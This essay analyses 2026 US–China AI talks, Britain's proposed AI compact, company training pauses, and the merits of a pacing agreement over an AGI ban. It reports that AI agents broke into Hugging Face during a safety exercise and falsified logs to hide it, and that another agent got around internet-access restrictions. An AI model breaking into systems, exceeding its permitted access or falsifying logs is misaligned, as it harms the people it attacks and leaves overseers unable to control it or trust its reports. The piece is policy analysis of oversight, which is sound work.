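The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI after Trump visited China in May 2026, as Quartz (2026) reports. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, called the discussions constructive but reported no agreement on the system, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The US trade representative said export controls on chips were not part of the proposed talks.

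Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. In the looser Chinese account, the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, does not count this as arms control, because it includes no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares it with Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made each side less likely to misread the other.

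Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even a channel for warnings would require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. One likely trigger, he said, is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had already done this in July, when nearly 700 of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

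A government that reports such an incident also reveals something about how capable its systems are. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. If a rival learned from a warning how close the other side was to AGI, it might speed up, as the teams do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

An accused government also might not respond promptly. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, so China would have to change how it handles a crisis to meet that first deadline.

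Two scholars in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have proposed going further. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. The proposals would limit how states use AI rather than how capable it becomes. The published summary includes no inspection body, so each state would still have to trust the other to comply.

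Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship can support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this position is also difficult, because the state that is behind may see racing as its best chance.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

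Bessent said in November that the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange as a separate session. The public results came from Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Still, the announcement was a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. It came during a series of US technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and it may be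 a small example of frightening events changing what a government will consider.

Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second rule is weaker, since a drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Bessent then repeated only the second, saying that no major operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

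No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China could therefore deny having promised anything about military operations without contradicting its own account. Both armed forces also have reasons to interpret the understanding loosely. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies.

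### Reluctance in Washington and suspicion in Beijing

Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. That position is compatible with guardrails agreed between two countries, provided they cost little. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". An effective ban on AGI would very probably destroy that much, at least on paper, because investors have valued AI companies expecting much more capable systems.

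Bessent has given two reasons for not pausing AI development, and an agreement with China would fully address only one of them. On 8 September he said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. Taken literally, this is the position of a hunter in Jervis's Stag Hunt, who would cooperate if he trusted the other hunter. The think tank argues that the administration should at least try to discuss pacing with China. In November, however, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" because advanced American models are its best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. A verified Chinese halt would not fully address that concern, because attackers could keep using the Chinese models that anyone can already download.

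China's government puts AI under the arms control department of its foreign ministry, and its disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But the government also argues that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it regards many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Washington must have encouraged that view when it tightened its rules on chips and remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A ban would need much the same controls, including a register of chips and restrictions on who may buy them. To persuade Beijing that these were not another embargo, the United States would have to accept them for its own chips too.

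Sun writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that both countries have an interest in continued engagement, whichever party governs in Washington. But he expects distrust and the difficulty of verification to limit deeper cooperation, especially on AI and nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this, because verification would require each side to expose the forces it most wants to hide.

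The Chinese and American governments are taking steps that would make a later agreement harder. Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Trump said after Shenzhen that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. The notes to the draft treaty instead suggest keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries. If each superpower keeps its chips at home, either could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run, and nobody else could cut the power.

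### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. He calls it the Manchester Compact, after the city where the G20's leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, under the compact humans would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits.

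The compact does not limit capability or compute. But its reporting duty could give governments a way to learn about serious incidents from their own companies, which Triolo thinks the US–China channel lacks. Independent assessors would also gain practice at examining advanced AI without leaking its secrets, though examining willing companies is much easier than catching a government that has decided to cheat.

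Burnham based his case on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is "highly uncertain" but thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute believes this has brought AI that improves itself without human involvement much closer in recent months. The institute also says there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Supporters of a ban argue from similar premises, but the British government has drawn a far milder conclusion.

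The compact would need the United States and China to agree to it. When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could bring them together on supervising AI, he said it "feels challenging", as Hornung reports in *Burnham*. People familiar with the British plans told Politico that the government may have to build something like a coalition of the willing, and one said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises Politico's report, adds that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move when he receives the presidency in Miami.

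An agreement among middle powers would have little power over the leading developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. It would also come late, after training methods had improved for another year, and Burnham himself has said that the world cannot wait for the Manchester meeting.

### Companies that slowed down

Some AI companies have gone further than governments in one respect by pausing some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until late August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Anthropic halted its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer.

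These pauses show that a company will accept some loss when its own systems alarm it, which is the kind of fear that supporters of a ban want governments to feel. But each company paused to fix a particular fault and meant to continue afterwards. The two-week delay was also small, about a thirteenth of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues think the United States has over China, although rivals within the United States are much closer to each other. Nobody outside the companies could fully confirm what had stopped, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

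Promises to stop for longer have proved fragile. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced that policy with one under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a single company, since stopping alone may hand the lead to a less careful developer. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race. In 2025, Brundage had noticed similar escape clauses in the policies of three leading companies.

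In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. In a second part, published in November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of the most advanced development, IBTimes UK reports. Under a law, companies could no longer use domestic competitors as an excuse not to stop, but they could still point to foreign ones.

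### Would a moving limit hold better than a ban?

A pacing agreement might reduce the temptation to cheat that a ban creates. Any secret project would eventually get ahead under a ban, but under a pacing agreement it would have to advance faster than the lawful ones. Suppose a secret project, short of chips and staff, advances at 30% of the speed of an open race. After two years, it would be about seven months ahead if everyone else had stopped, measured in progress at racing speed. If lawful developers had continued at half speed, it would be almost five months behind them.

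In practice a cheating state would do better than this, because it could secretly train its own companies' newest legal model further and so always stay somewhat ahead of what the rules permit. But its rivals would also have working labs and could respond within days or weeks, much as in the agreements based on proof of use that Aarne and Petrie consider.

The drawback of pacing is that violations are harder to detect. Under a ban, a new model far better than any existing one is itself evidence of cheating, but under a pacing agreement its owner can say that it found a better method. In the earlier example, a state with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3 needed a 25% chance of detection to be deterred. If pacing halved the gain, a 14% chance would be enough. But if pacing also cut the chance of detection from 30% to 10%, it would fail to deter a state that a ban would have deterred.

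A high limit makes counting compute easier in one way. In the earlier example, a 5% accounting error for 100,000 H100s could hide 16 times as much compute as the MIRI limit allows, but that amount is only about 3% of a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This advantage disappears as the lawful industry grows, because a 5% error across three million inspected chips would hide almost enough compute for a run at the higher limit.

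States would also have to agree on a fair pace. If each could advance at the same rate, the United States would keep its lead, and Beijing would see another attempt to preserve American dominance. If both had to stay under the same ceiling, China could catch up, and Washington has said repeatedly that it must stay ahead. A ban raises the same problem when the parties first set the limit, but a pacing agreement raises it again at every review. Regular reviews discourage cheating, since a state that expects to bargain again next year has more to lose by cheating now. But they also give each government a chance every year to demand a faster pace because of something its rival has done.

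A ban and a pacing agreement are more alike than they sound. If developers in an open race quadruple the compute in their largest training runs each year and triple their efficiency, their models improve as if compute had grown twelvefold. Freezing the size of the largest run would cut this annual growth in "effective compute" to threefold, and halving the permitted size every year would cut it to 1.5-fold. A ban whose members could not agree to lower the compute cap would therefore become a pacing agreement.

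### The answer from supporters of a ban

Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone can accept all of these advantages and still object that pacing only delays the disaster, because even a stable agreement would permit superintelligence eventually. The table shows how long it would take to reach a dangerous system at each pace, depending on how much more effective compute that system needs than today's systems.

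| Yearly growth in effective compute | Danger at 10 times today's level | Danger at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (open race) | 11 months | 2.8 years |
| 3-fold (largest run frozen) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5-fold (largest run halved yearly) | 5.7 years | 17 years |

If the danger is far off, even a moderate slowdown gives researchers many extra years to learn how to control AI, but if it is near, freezing the size of the largest training run gains little more than a year. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limit so low. If AI automated AI research, efficiency might also grow much faster than threefold a year, and states that thought they had chosen a slow pace could lose control of it.

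Supporters of pacing can answer that a limit offers no protection if nobody accepts it. The MIRI group itself suggests proceeding in stages, but the process could stop after the first. A pacing agreement that required chip registration and inspections would put much of what a ban needs in place while that was still possible. An agreement only to hold talks, which is all that Washington and Beijing have put in writing since September, would let more unregistered chips and better training methods spread in the meantime.
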